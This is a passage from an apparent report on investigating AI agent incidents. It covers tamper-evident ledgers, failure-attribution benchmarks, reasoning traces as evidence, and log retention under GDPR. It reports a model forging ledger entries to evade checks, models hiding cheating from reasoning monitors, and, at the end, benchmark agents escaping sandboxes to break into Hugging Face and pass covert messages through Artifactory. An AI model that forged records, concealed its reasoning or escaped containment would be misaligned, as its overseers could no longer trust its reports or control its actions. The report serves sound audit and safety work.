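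That reduced the false alarms to one, but an exemption written after seeing them would be expected to remove them. A company that connects a new harness should therefore expect many false alarms until its engineers learn the format.

The last row is better evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before the first run. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they also compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the reverse check flagged every one.

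The search for omissions reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean records. The gaps were real, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. An alert from the comparison therefore means two accounts disagree, which may be due to a bug rather than dishonesty.

Dai and colleagues later tested the two remaining harnesses under the same rules. The comparison detected 52 of the 56 alterations and flagged none of the 56 clean records. Five of the 52 detections count only because the researchers decoded a database file that their planned scoring program couldn't read properly.

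They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, always through the same gap in the matching. A one-line repair, written after the first 50 attempts, stopped all of the next 50, but the repaired version wrongly flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

### What the ledger misses

The ledger contains only what crosses one of the two boundaries, so it can't be used to confirm text that stays inside the harness. For the last tool output of a run, it contains only the program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

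A harness can also give the model false results. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result went into both the copy of the model's traffic and the harness's record, so the two agreed. The test's exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without it. The second writer therefore needs both boundaries. A payment would be harder to check this way, because an exit code may show that the payment program ran without error but not which account received the money.

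Two matching records can also contain the same false information. In the original invoice case, the harness may have recorded events accurately. Its record and the ledger would then both show that the checking agent read the letter and reported the account number, which was the thief's. An investigator could learn from the ledger what the agents did, but not that the letter was forged.

The more serious limitation is that the study assumes an honest operator. Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, and in the invoice dispute that would be the company the supplier distrusts. The study is also a preprint, and it covers only one operator, five harnesses and short programming tasks. Agents that run for days, or hand work to agents at other companies, might produce discrepancies that did not appear in these tests. Dai and colleagues did write down their predictions before each of the later experiments,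 and they report every one that failed. Of the 59 predictions, 45 held as written.

### Who could keep the second record

Someone other than the operator has to hold a record of the run in case the operator is dishonest. The parties who could hold it would see different parts of the invoice case.

| Second writer | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another team at the company, running a gateway | Tool calls that pass through the gateway | Calls that go around it |
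| Model provider | All text sent to and from the model, including the letter | What the tools did |
| Cloud host | Programs, files and network connections | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Counterparty, such as the bank | The payment order as it arrived | Almost everything that happened before it |

An internal gateway is the easiest to set up. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. To protect privacy, the gateway should keep only the fields that the decision requires, such as the account, amount, time and approval. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log outside the agent's machine in which the encrypted content of old entries can later be erased while their hashes are kept, so the chain can still be verified. But someone with full control of that log could rewrite all of it without detection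 unless an outsider holds a hash. The supplier may also distrust a gateway team that works for the company.

A gateway's record can be ambiguous too. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. To settle this, the gateway needs to record which program made each call.

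The model provider already receives the text, so it learns nothing new during the run. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls. A company would have to check that its provider stores every call before relying on those copies.

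It would also have to accept that the provider keeps suppliers' letters and bank details for as long as a dispute might arise. The provider has little stake in whether an employee or an agent made the payment, but it does have a stake in whether its model misread the letter. A provider that also makes the harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, controls both records.

A cloud host has no obvious stake in the invoice dispute. Dai and colleagues ran the environment side of their ledger themselves, so their results don't show how well an outside host would run it. To record programs and files, the host would need a monitor inside the company's machine, where it might also see unrelated business data. That seems a serious drawback, especially since someone would still have to interpret the records.

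The counterparty is a better choice when the dispute is about one outside action. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should write a receipt. In the invoice case it would work as follows:

1. The bank checks the agent's access token, which contains an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The bank carries out or refuses the payment and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and response.
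3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner finds the receipt using a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge the receipt, because neither has the bank's signing key. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes.

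Publishing receipts reduces privacy even though outsiders can't read them. The log shows which service signed each receipt and which token it concerns, so an observer could count an agent's dealings with a particular bank. The scheme also produces no receipts when an agent avoids participating services, and it can't detect a single false receipt from a bank that colludes with the operator. A log operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others. In the invoice dispute, the payables company would probably own the key, so the supplier would still need the company's cooperation to read anything.

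The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

For payments, however, banks already keep an independent record. If the company's monthly check compares the agent log against the bank statement as well as the statement against the log, it also exposes log entries for payments that never happened. Bank records wouldn't cover the letter or the handover to the checking agent. For those, the company could use a gateway operated by another team and ask the model provider to keep its copies only for runs that involve a change of bank. With about 200 such changes a year, the provider would have to retain only a small part of the company's correspondence.

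## Whether the record can explain why an agent acted

If the payables company has a second writer whose ledger matches the harness's record on every entry, an auditor can be fairly sure what both agents did. The supplier's lawyer will still ask which step lost the money, and the company's engineers will ask why the checking agent accepted a letter as proof of a bank account.

A record of an agent's actions does not directly show whether a step caused a loss or why the model chose that step. Establishing that a step caused the loss requires knowing what would have happened without it, and the log covers only the run that took place. The reason for the model's choice lies in a calculation over billions of numbers, and no harness logs that calculation.

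Raza and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, though people often use one name for both. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal workings. Explainability is the capacity to give reasons that make sense to the people affected. The engineers want interpretability, while the supplier wants explainability. Researchers designed most methods for both to explain single predictions, so the methods tend to explain isolated steps of a run but not how those steps connect.

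### Three definitions of the responsible step

The search for the cause of a failed run is called failure attribution. The task is to read the trace and name the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define that step by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ(i, t). The mistake is decisive if

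Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest point at which it became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the failure is attributed to that agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired. If an agent faithfully carries out an instruction that already contains the error, the failure is attributed to the instruction.

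These definitions can pick different steps from the same record of the invoice run.

| Definition | Step it would pick |
|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction saves the run | 09:03:31, the checking agent confirms the number |
| Point at which failure became inevitable | 09:03:40, the payables agent pays without the phone call that the company's rule requires |
| Earliest unrepaired error, traced back through instructions | 09:03:02, the request to the checking agent, if it said to rely on the supplier's letter |

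If an outside verification firm runs the checking agent, the definition of "root cause" could determine which company gets the blame. An audit that names a root cause should therefore state which definition it uses.

### How often automated attribution is right

Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues built for their definition, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models given the same logs identified the agent responsible for a failure at most 53.5% of the time, and the step responsible at most 14.2% of the time.

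*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces containing 841 errors and asked models to identify each error's type and the span where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on the two together. Scores fell as traces grew longer, and some traces were too long for the models to read. A human annotator needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

Those models are more than a year old, and the tests were also flawed. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found a trace in *TRAIL* where an agent repeats the same malformed tool call. The official labels place the error at the tool's span in two steps and at the model's span in the next two, so a model that answered consistently would be marked wrong on some steps. The logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not what it had read, and Chen and colleagues estimate that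 developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs.

Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. It adds the missing inputs by recording everything the agent received at each step, along with the task, the agents' settings and the system's design. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to measure how much worse the attributions became. In these tests, the model doing the attribution had the correct answer to the original task.

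| Material available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No task, settings or design | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agent outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace, plus the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The rise from 17% to 30% is a gain of 13 percentage points. The paper calls it a 76% improvement, which is correct as a relative figure. *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 candidate steps per run in most of this data, so 30% is far better than guessing, but it still means naming the wrong step seven times out of ten. Without the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often won't have, the full trace gave 59% and 26%.

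Companies should log what each agent reads, including the chat history that OpenTelemetry traces omit by default.

### Training a model to find the step

Labelled failures are scarce because labelling them by hand is slow. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates labels automatically in two ways. For a failed run, a language model given the right answer goes through the steps in order, proposes a small correction to each, and reruns the system from there. The decisive step is the first one whose correction makes the run succeed. For a successful run, the program damages one step, and if the run then fails, that step is decisive by construction.

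This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train a model with eight billion parameters. On Who&When, with the correct answer available, the model did better than much larger ones.

| Model | Hand-built systems: agent / step | Generated systems: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer's model | 69.1% / 20.7% | 69.6% / 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.9% / 17.2% | 57.9% / 40.7% |
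| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9% / 13.3% | 66.7% / 31.3% |

The labels from failed runs may be wrong, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run and the procedure stops at the first success. If a rerun succeeds by luck, the program labels a harmless step near the start as the cause of the failure. Repeating each rerun would reduce this error but multiply the computation. The attributions still seem useful, since feeding them back to three agent systems raised their scores by 4.8% to 14.2%. That is evidence that they help engineers, who can tolerate a wrong lead, but a company accused of losing €48,200 needs more reliable attributions.

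### Long runs and disagreeing readers

*LongRCA Bench* tests attribution on 1,140 real failures that average 156 recorded steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps follow the one that went wrong. Five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When cases, but in 3% to 13% of the LongRCA Bench cases. The paper's method, which retrieves suspicious steps and then checks the earlier instructions behind them, found it in 24.1%.

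It named the right role in 51.1% of cases. Always blaming the role that fails most often in each kind of task would have been right in 40.3%, so the improvement is only 10.8 percentage points.

*FALAT* (2026) shows that a method can score much lower on another benchmark than in its own published tests. In its own tests, the method found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from generated systems and 29.1% of runs from hand-built ones. In *LongRCA Bench*, the same method, running on a different model, found it in 2.8%. The two evaluations differ in task as well as length, so length alone may not explain the drop.

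Early errors are especially hard to find because their effects surface late. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, attribution was right for 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run and 52% of those that began in the last third. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the model a map of which steps influenced which. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised accuracy on failures at step 5 or later from 10.8% to 40.5%. Overall, the method identified the exact step for 55.2% of failures and came within three steps for 84%, which would help an investigator decide where to start reading.

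People disagree about the answer too. When two annotators labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but an opposing lawyer could reasonably question how much weight a single expert's choice of step should carry.

### Tracing the payment back through a graph

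A causal graph makes the reasoning behind an attribution easier to inspect. *AgentTrace* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026), which is unrelated to the logging framework of the same name, describes a simple version. Each action is a point in the graph, and a program draws three kinds of arrow between the points. Sequential arrows join consecutive actions by the same agent, communication arrows join a sent message to its receipt, and data arrows join the action that produced a piece of data to the action that used it.

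The relevant part of the invoice run would have seven points:

```
1  payables agent   lists the invoices due
2  payables agent   asks for a check of the bank details
3  checking agent   searches the mailbox
4  checking agent   opens the altered PDF
5  checking agent   reports the number as confirmed
6  payables agent   accepts the number
7  payables agent   pays €48,200
```

The program starts at the payment and follows the arrows backwards. The first step reaches point 6, the payables agent's previous action, and point 4, where the account number came from. The second step reaches points 2, 3 and 5, and the third reaches point 1. The program leaves out the other thirteen payments because they came later and no arrows lead from them to this one.

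The graph doesn't show which of the six earlier points was at fault. Wang's program ranks them with a weighted score in which an action's position in the run counts for 70% and its place in the network of arrows for 20%. The text's content counts for only 5%, and the program scores it by features such as length and words like "error" and "maybe". A well-made forgery contains neither word, so the letter's text would barely affect the ranking.

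On 550 synthetic failures, the program ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, against 68.5% for GPT-4, and took about 0.12 seconds. Ranking steps by position alone put the true cause first in 87.3% of cases. The generator had put 60% of the planted faults in steps 2 and 3, but the program did nearly as well on late faults, so it wasn't just choosing an early step. Still, the high score from position alone suggests that the scenarios followed a pattern that real runs may not. Wang replies that early plans shape everything after them in real systems too. Chen and colleagues' data partly support him, since failures clustered near the start in two of their three systems but were spread out in the third.

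Every synthetic case also had exactly one cause. The most common reason the program failed was that several steps could plausibly be blamed, which is normal in a dispute like this one.

Other methods try to separate causes from symptoms. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) adds a test of what would have happened if a suspect step had been different. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) distinguishes anomalies, errors and failures in the graph. In the invoice run, the new account number is an anomaly, the confirmation is an error and the payment is the failure. Nearly all of the company's 200 yearly changes of bank are honest, so distinguishing anomalies from errors protects agents' developers from false accusations.

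Graphs of this kind have no node for something that didn't happen. Nobody phoned the supplier, and the harness had no check requiring a call, but neither omission appears as an action in the trace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame, and advises investigators to rule out the test and the environment first. They can do this by changing one component at a time, such as the harness, and seeing whether the failure follows the agent. If the evidence can't separate the plausible causes, the guide's verdict is "unresolved".

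### What reasoning text is worth as evidence

The checking agent wrote in its reasoning trace that the letterhead matches, so the number is good. This remark seems to answer the engineers' question, but whether they should believe it is disputed.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have agents' chains of thought. They cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought clearly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. An action log might have shown only that the tests didn't run, which could equally have been an accident.

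The text was also written before the action it concerns and before the dispute. Asking the payables agent eleven days later why it paid is much less useful, because the model would read whatever log it was given and write a plausible account, as it would for any other agent's run.

The reasoning text may leave out factors that influenced the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions differ from accounts work, but the result is enough to show that a factor's absence from the reasoning doesn't prove it played no part. If the checking agent's trace doesn't mention the letter's urgent tone, the tone may still have mattered.

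Training can also change what the text reveals. Baker and others at OpenAI, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore can't assume that a trace from this year's model is as informative as one from last year's. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it is less useful for judging what the model is doing.

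Chen and colleagues give a more practical reason not to rely on reasoning text. They attribute the poor results on output-only logs to missing inputs rather than missing reasoning, since the Who&When dataset already includes some reasoning snippets. Their experiment measured how well a model could find the faulty step, so it can't show that reasoning text is useless for explaining why an agent acted. It does suggest that a company that can store only the agent's inputs or its reasoning should keep the inputs.

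The remark about the letterhead is most useful as a hypothesis to test. The company could run the checking agent 50 times on the altered letter and 50 times on a copy without the letterhead, with no real payments. If the agent confirmed the number 40 times with the letterhead and 5 times without it, the letterhead clearly made a difference. If the counts were about equal, the letterhead was probably not the real reason the agent confirmed the number.

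Even a clear result would describe the agent's behaviour and not its inner workings. The engineers would learn that a genuine letterhead makes this agent more likely to accept a false number. They could then set the harness not to accept letters as proof, even without knowing what happened inside the model.

### An audit that a non-specialist can read

The supplier, the insurer and the head of finance won't read spans or causal graphs. Raza and colleagues say that people affected by an agent's decision keep asking why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. The last question is the most pressing for the supplier, who wants to know whether and when the €48,200 will arrive. No trace contains that answer.

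The proposed Minimal Explanation Packet would combine a summary of the plan, the tool calls with their inputs and outputs, hashes of the evidence, and the relevant policies. The contents are sensible, but the proposal includes no user testing. A packet can contain everything an auditor needs and still be unreadable to a supplier.

A readable audit could start with a two- or three-sentence summary, such as "Our software paid your invoice to a thief's account because it accepted a forged letter. Our rules required a phone call to you first, and we have found no sign that anyone made one." Below the summary, each finding needs a link to its evidence and a plain statement of how certain the finding is.

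| Finding | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| €48,200 went to an account that isn't the supplier's | Bank statement; supplier's own account details | Confirmed by outside records |
| The account number came from an altered letter | Fingerprint of the PDF; supplier's copy of the letter | Confirmed by comparing the two |
| Nobody phoned the supplier | No call in the agent's log or the office phone records | Likely; a call from a private mobile would not appear |
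| The checking agent relied on the letterhead | Its reasoning text | The agent's own statement; not tested |
| The missing phone call was the main cause | Company rule; head of finance's interview | The investigator's judgment |
| Who altered the letter | None | Unresolved |

The fourth row needs the clearest mark, perhaps a different colour or a box around the text, because readers easily mistake an agent's account of itself for independent evidence. The language models that examined records in *Hearsay* often made this mistake, and a busy manager may be no more careful. The mark should be in words as well as colour so that it stays with the statement when somebody copies it into an email or a slide.

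An attribution tool that finds the right step in 30% of benchmark cases doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of being right about the invoice, because the invoice run may be much easier or harder than the benchmark. It is better to express uncertainty by saying what could change the finding, as the third row does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the tool's proposal separately from the attribution that a person signs. The head of finance can then see whether somebody checked the conclusion, and an investigator can see whether that person ever disagrees with the tool.

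Software can draft the summary. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses three agents to condense traces, look for causes and write a report, though the report's quality depends on the underlying model and may suffer on specialised material. A simple program should then check that every linked record exists and contains the text quoted from it. This would catch an invented source but not a summary that leaves out the phone-call rule, so a person who knows the rule still has to read the draft.

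The company could easily test whether readers understand the page by giving it to someone in the purchasing department and asking where the money went, what the company still doesn't know and which finding is supported only by the agent's own account. If the reader says the letterhead is a proven cause, the page needs rewriting.

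## How much to record, how long to keep it and who may read it

A fuller record gives a better chance of explaining what happened to the €48,200, but it also holds more information about people who had nothing to do with the payment. To show that nobody phoned the supplier, an investigator has to search the office phone records, which also list every other call the staff made. The mailbox search that found the altered letter may also have returned a colleague's sick note, and a full log of the run would contain a copy of the note.

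### Why a company might record less

An agent's log brings together material that a company normally keeps apart. In one run, the payables agent might read suppliers' bank details, negotiated prices and employees' messages, and a badly written command might print an API key. The mailbox and the supplier file have their own access rules, but an engineer who opens the log to investigate a slow run can read all of it. France's data-protection authority, CNIL (2021), advises companies to avoid copying the data a system processes into its logs.

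Logs can also become a way of watching people. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addresses this risk in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*, the guide calls operational logs "shadow memory" and accepts that they help auditors, but warns of "hyper-surveillance" of users and misuse by authorised staff. For example, a manager who can open the payables log to look for fraud can also see how late employees work and how often they ask the agent for help. Employees who know this may stop giving reasons for their instructions, which would make the log less useful to investigators.

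The log would also attract thieves. It contains suppliers' account numbers, copies of genuine letters and remarks that show what leads the checking agent to accept a change of bank. Anyone planning a second forgery would learn more from it than from the mailbox. Backups and a second writer's ledger give thieves more places to try to steal this information.

### Why investigators want more

Investigators argue that nobody knows in advance which text will matter. According to the legal news site Mondaq, CNIL recommends that web filters that decrypt employees' traffic keep the content of a request only if they detect something malicious. A similar rule for agents would have meant discarding the supplier's letter, because no filter had flagged it.

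In Help Net Security's interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue discusses incidents in which employees used AI tools without permission. She says that firewall records of connections to AI services have often disappeared before her team arrives, and that companies have spent three days looking for logs before reporting that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She gives no counts, and her employer sells help with such incidents.

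Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A reviewer who sees only one variation may find nothing unusual.

A company that deletes its own logs may hope that the model provider has a copy. The providers' documentation gives these periods.

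| Record | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default |
| Stored state from OpenAI's agents service | Until the customer deletes it |
| Prompts and answers from Anthropic's Covered Models, its most capable ones | 30 days by default |
| Transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
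| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to two years |

The first two rows come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and its support pages. A 30-day copy would still have existed when the supplier complained after 11 days, but not when the Australian government heard about the access to its Medicare portal after 84 days. OpenAI creates its abuse logs to enforce its own policies, so customers shouldn't treat them as an archive.

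Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after replying. This protects trade secrets, but the provider then has no second record of what happened. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using its Covered Models, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search the logs for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff.

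OpenAI previewed a similar arrangement in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its employees would see an alert's category and severity, but not the text that triggered it.

Both designs settle a dispute between provider and customer. They are less useful to the supplier, who distrusts the customer, because the customer now holds the log and the keys and could delete either. A hash kept by the provider would expose a rewritten log, but the customer could still refuse to produce the log.

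### What a fleet's logs would cost

To estimate the storage, suppose a large company has 1,000 agents and each does 100 runs a day. A run makes 20 calls to a model, each adding 2,000 tokens of new text. A token takes four bytes, the company keeps everything for 183 days, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month. A company should replace these assumptions with its own numbers.

A run then contains 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens of distinct text, or 160 kilobytes. But the harness sends the whole conversation again with every call, so a log of complete requests holds

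2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens,

or 1.68 megabytes, about ten times as much. The fleet's 100,000 daily runs would build up the following archives.

| What the company keeps | Size after 183 days | Cost a month | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request in full | 30.7 TB | $615 | Nothing that the model received |
| Each new piece of text once | 2.9 TB | $59 | The exact request, if the harness shortened or rearranged the text |
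| Structured fields without text, 512 bytes per call | 187 GB | $4 | The letter and the agents' messages |
| A random 1% of runs, each text once | 29 GB | Under $1 | 99 runs out of 100 |
| One 32-byte hash per call | 12 GB | Under $1 | All content, unless someone else has an exact copy |

Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to record less text. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens. Sending the model 420,000 tokens would cost $4.20 before discounts for repeated text, while storing them for six months would cost about $0.0002. Even with a 95% discount, sending the tokens would cost about 1,000 times as much as storing them.

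Other costs are higher. A searchable log service charging $0.50 per gigabyte received would bill about $2,600 a month for the complete requests. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space, because 20 images of 500 kilobytes per run would add 183 terabytes over the six months. Staff also have to protect the archive and search it when someone asks what it contains about them.

Sampling by risk loses much less than random sampling. The payables company could keep the full text of the 200 or so runs a year that involve a change of bank, which would take up 32 megabytes at 160 kilobytes each. But this sample would miss a fraud of a kind the company hadn't thought of.

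Hashes alone are useful only while the original survives elsewhere. If someone has deleted the letter, or saved it again in a slightly different format, the hash matches nothing.

### Append-only records and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company delete their personal data in certain circumstances. Suppose the supplier's accountant, whose name is on the letter, asks for this two years later. If her name is in record 2 of a hash chain, deleting it changes the record, and the chain fails verification just as it would after tampering.

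The right has exceptions, including one for data needed in a legal claim, so the company could probably refuse during the dispute. But once the dispute is over, it can't keep her name just because its software makes deletion awkward. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, tells companies in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a breach of the GDPR. They have to plan for erasure when they design the system. Otherwise, the board warns, they may have to delete the whole chain.

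The guidelines matter most to companies that publish records on a blockchain. Part of the text doesn't apply to a chain that one company creates and controls for itself, though the board suggests the same protective measures may help there.

The usual solution is to keep the content outside the chain. For content cᵢ, the company picks a long random number sᵢ, called a salt, and puts only their joint hash in the chain entry:

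eᵢ = (time, tool, H(sᵢ ∥ cᵢ)), hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ).

When the accountant's request arrives, the company deletes c₂ and s₂ from an ordinary database. Entry e₂ does not change, so the chain still verifies. According to the board, the transaction has then lost its meaning, but others can still use it to check the integrity of the rest.

The salt is necessary because anyone can test guesses against an unsalted hash. Suppose a thief knows a supplier's bank and needs only the ten-digit account number. There are 10¹⁰ possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion hashes a second can test them all in ten seconds. The board considers unsalted hashes generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain, and it treats even a salted hash as personal data.

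A Merkle proof can leak in the same way. To check record 2, the supplier receives the hash of record 1. If record 1 has few possible values, the supplier could work out its contents from the hash. A separate salt for every record prevents this.

### What each remedy leaves to prove

Keeping content apart from its hash is one of several ways to limit what a log reveals. They leave an investigator with different evidence.

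| Remedy | What an investigator can still prove |
|---|---|
| Content apart from its hash | Before deletion, that the content is unchanged; afterwards, only that an entry existed, when, and for which tool |
| Deleting an encryption key | That an encrypted record of a certain size existed |
| Encrypting single fields | The payment's time and amount, even after the key to a person's name is gone |
| Redaction at capture | Whatever the filter let through; nobody can recover the rest |
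| Tiered retention | Everything at first, later only the structured fields |
| Access limited by purpose | Everything, if the right person is allowed to look |

Deleting a key works only if the company also deletes every copy of it, including those in backups. The company also needs a separate key for each person or record, or one erasure request would make other people's data unreadable. The European board adds that encrypted data is still personal data and may become readable if someone breaks the algorithm. A company can later delete encrypted files from its own server but not from a public blockchain, so the board advises against putting encrypted personal data on one.

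Redacting passwords and API keys at capture is clearly right, because no auditor needs to read them. A keyed hash in their place would still show whether two runs used the same credential. Account numbers could be hashed too, so a monitor could detect that a number differs from the one in the supplier file without displaying either. Free text is harder to redact, because a filter that looks for names will miss some and may remove the name of the bank. Since the seal covers only the redacted text, an investigator can't check what was lost.

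The name of the person who approved a payment is personal data too, but without it the company can't use the record to assign responsibility. The company could replace the name with a code and keep the key to the codes elsewhere. This would follow the AEPD's advice to pseudonymise records, which Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* summarises. The company should delete the key only when nobody can reasonably still ask who approved the payment.

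People can also ask a company to correct their data, and Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that this right can extend to agents' logs. But replacing the thief's account number with the true one would destroy the evidence of the error. The European board accepts that adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one is sometimes enough, and companies should normally correct logs this way.

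Tiered retention seems the best starting point for the payables company. The company could delete the text of routine runs after 90 days and keep the text of changes of bank for a year, along with the tool calls, approvals and delegations from every run. A complaint or an alert should stop deletion for the runs it concerns. CNIL recommends keeping logs for six months to a year, and the EU AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, so one year fits both. Some outside evidence will last longer, because EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

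### Who may read the log

Deleting text from logs protects people's privacy, but it also removes evidence that an investigator may later need to help them. Limiting access instead preserves that evidence, but relies on the company to enforce the limits. CNIL recommends keeping logs separate from the main system, in storage where programs can add entries but not overwrite them, and granting access only to people who strictly need it.

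In the payables company, an engineer could see durations and error codes, while the reviewer of bank changes could open the letters in runs involving those changes. Opening any other run in full could require two people and a written reason. Managers shouldn't be able to use the log to assess staff, since the company collected it to investigate payments. Outside investigators may need access to text that the company has good reasons to withhold.

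Anthropic applies similar limits to the data it retains from Covered Models. By its own account, its employees can't read conversations by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each access. Someone outside the group has to read that log, or no one will notice when a reviewer opens a conversation out of curiosity.

### Measuring which records investigators use

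Neither side has much evidence about which records matter. The right retention period depends on how long problems take to surface. In a hypothetical case where half of them surface within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each further 30 days, deleting records after 30 days would lose the evidence for 50% of problems. Deleting them after 90 days would lose it for 12.5%, and after 180 days for under 2%. Few companies could supply their actual rates.

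Companies could collect data on which records investigators need with a short form at the end of each investigation. It would list the records the investigators opened, how old each one was, which ones supported a finding and which ones they wanted but couldn't find. The last item is essential because a count of the records used can't show what the log is missing. Companies would need many completed forms to draw firm conclusions. If none of 50 investigations used the agents' reasoning text, the true share that need it could still be as high as 6%.

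An experiment would be faster. Researchers could give several teams the same incident, remove a different kind of record from each team's copy and compare their conclusions, as Chen and colleagues did with models. Companies would also have to count how often logs leak or staff misuse them. If reasoning text rarely changes a conclusion but often turns up in leaks, companies should delete it early. If investigators' conclusions often depend on the documents an agent read, as they would here on the altered letter, there is a strong case for storing those documents longer, even though they contain the most personal data.

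## Reconstructing a large incident: the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

Something close to that experiment happened by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Three teams investigated the incident using different records. Hugging Face had its own platform logs and part of a log the agents left behind. OpenAI had its research systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI, had transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The three accounts are consistent on most of what happened but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve and whether the agents managed to falsify the record.

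### The intrusion in brief

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. The company had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure what the models could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

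Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another after they turned Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, into a message board.

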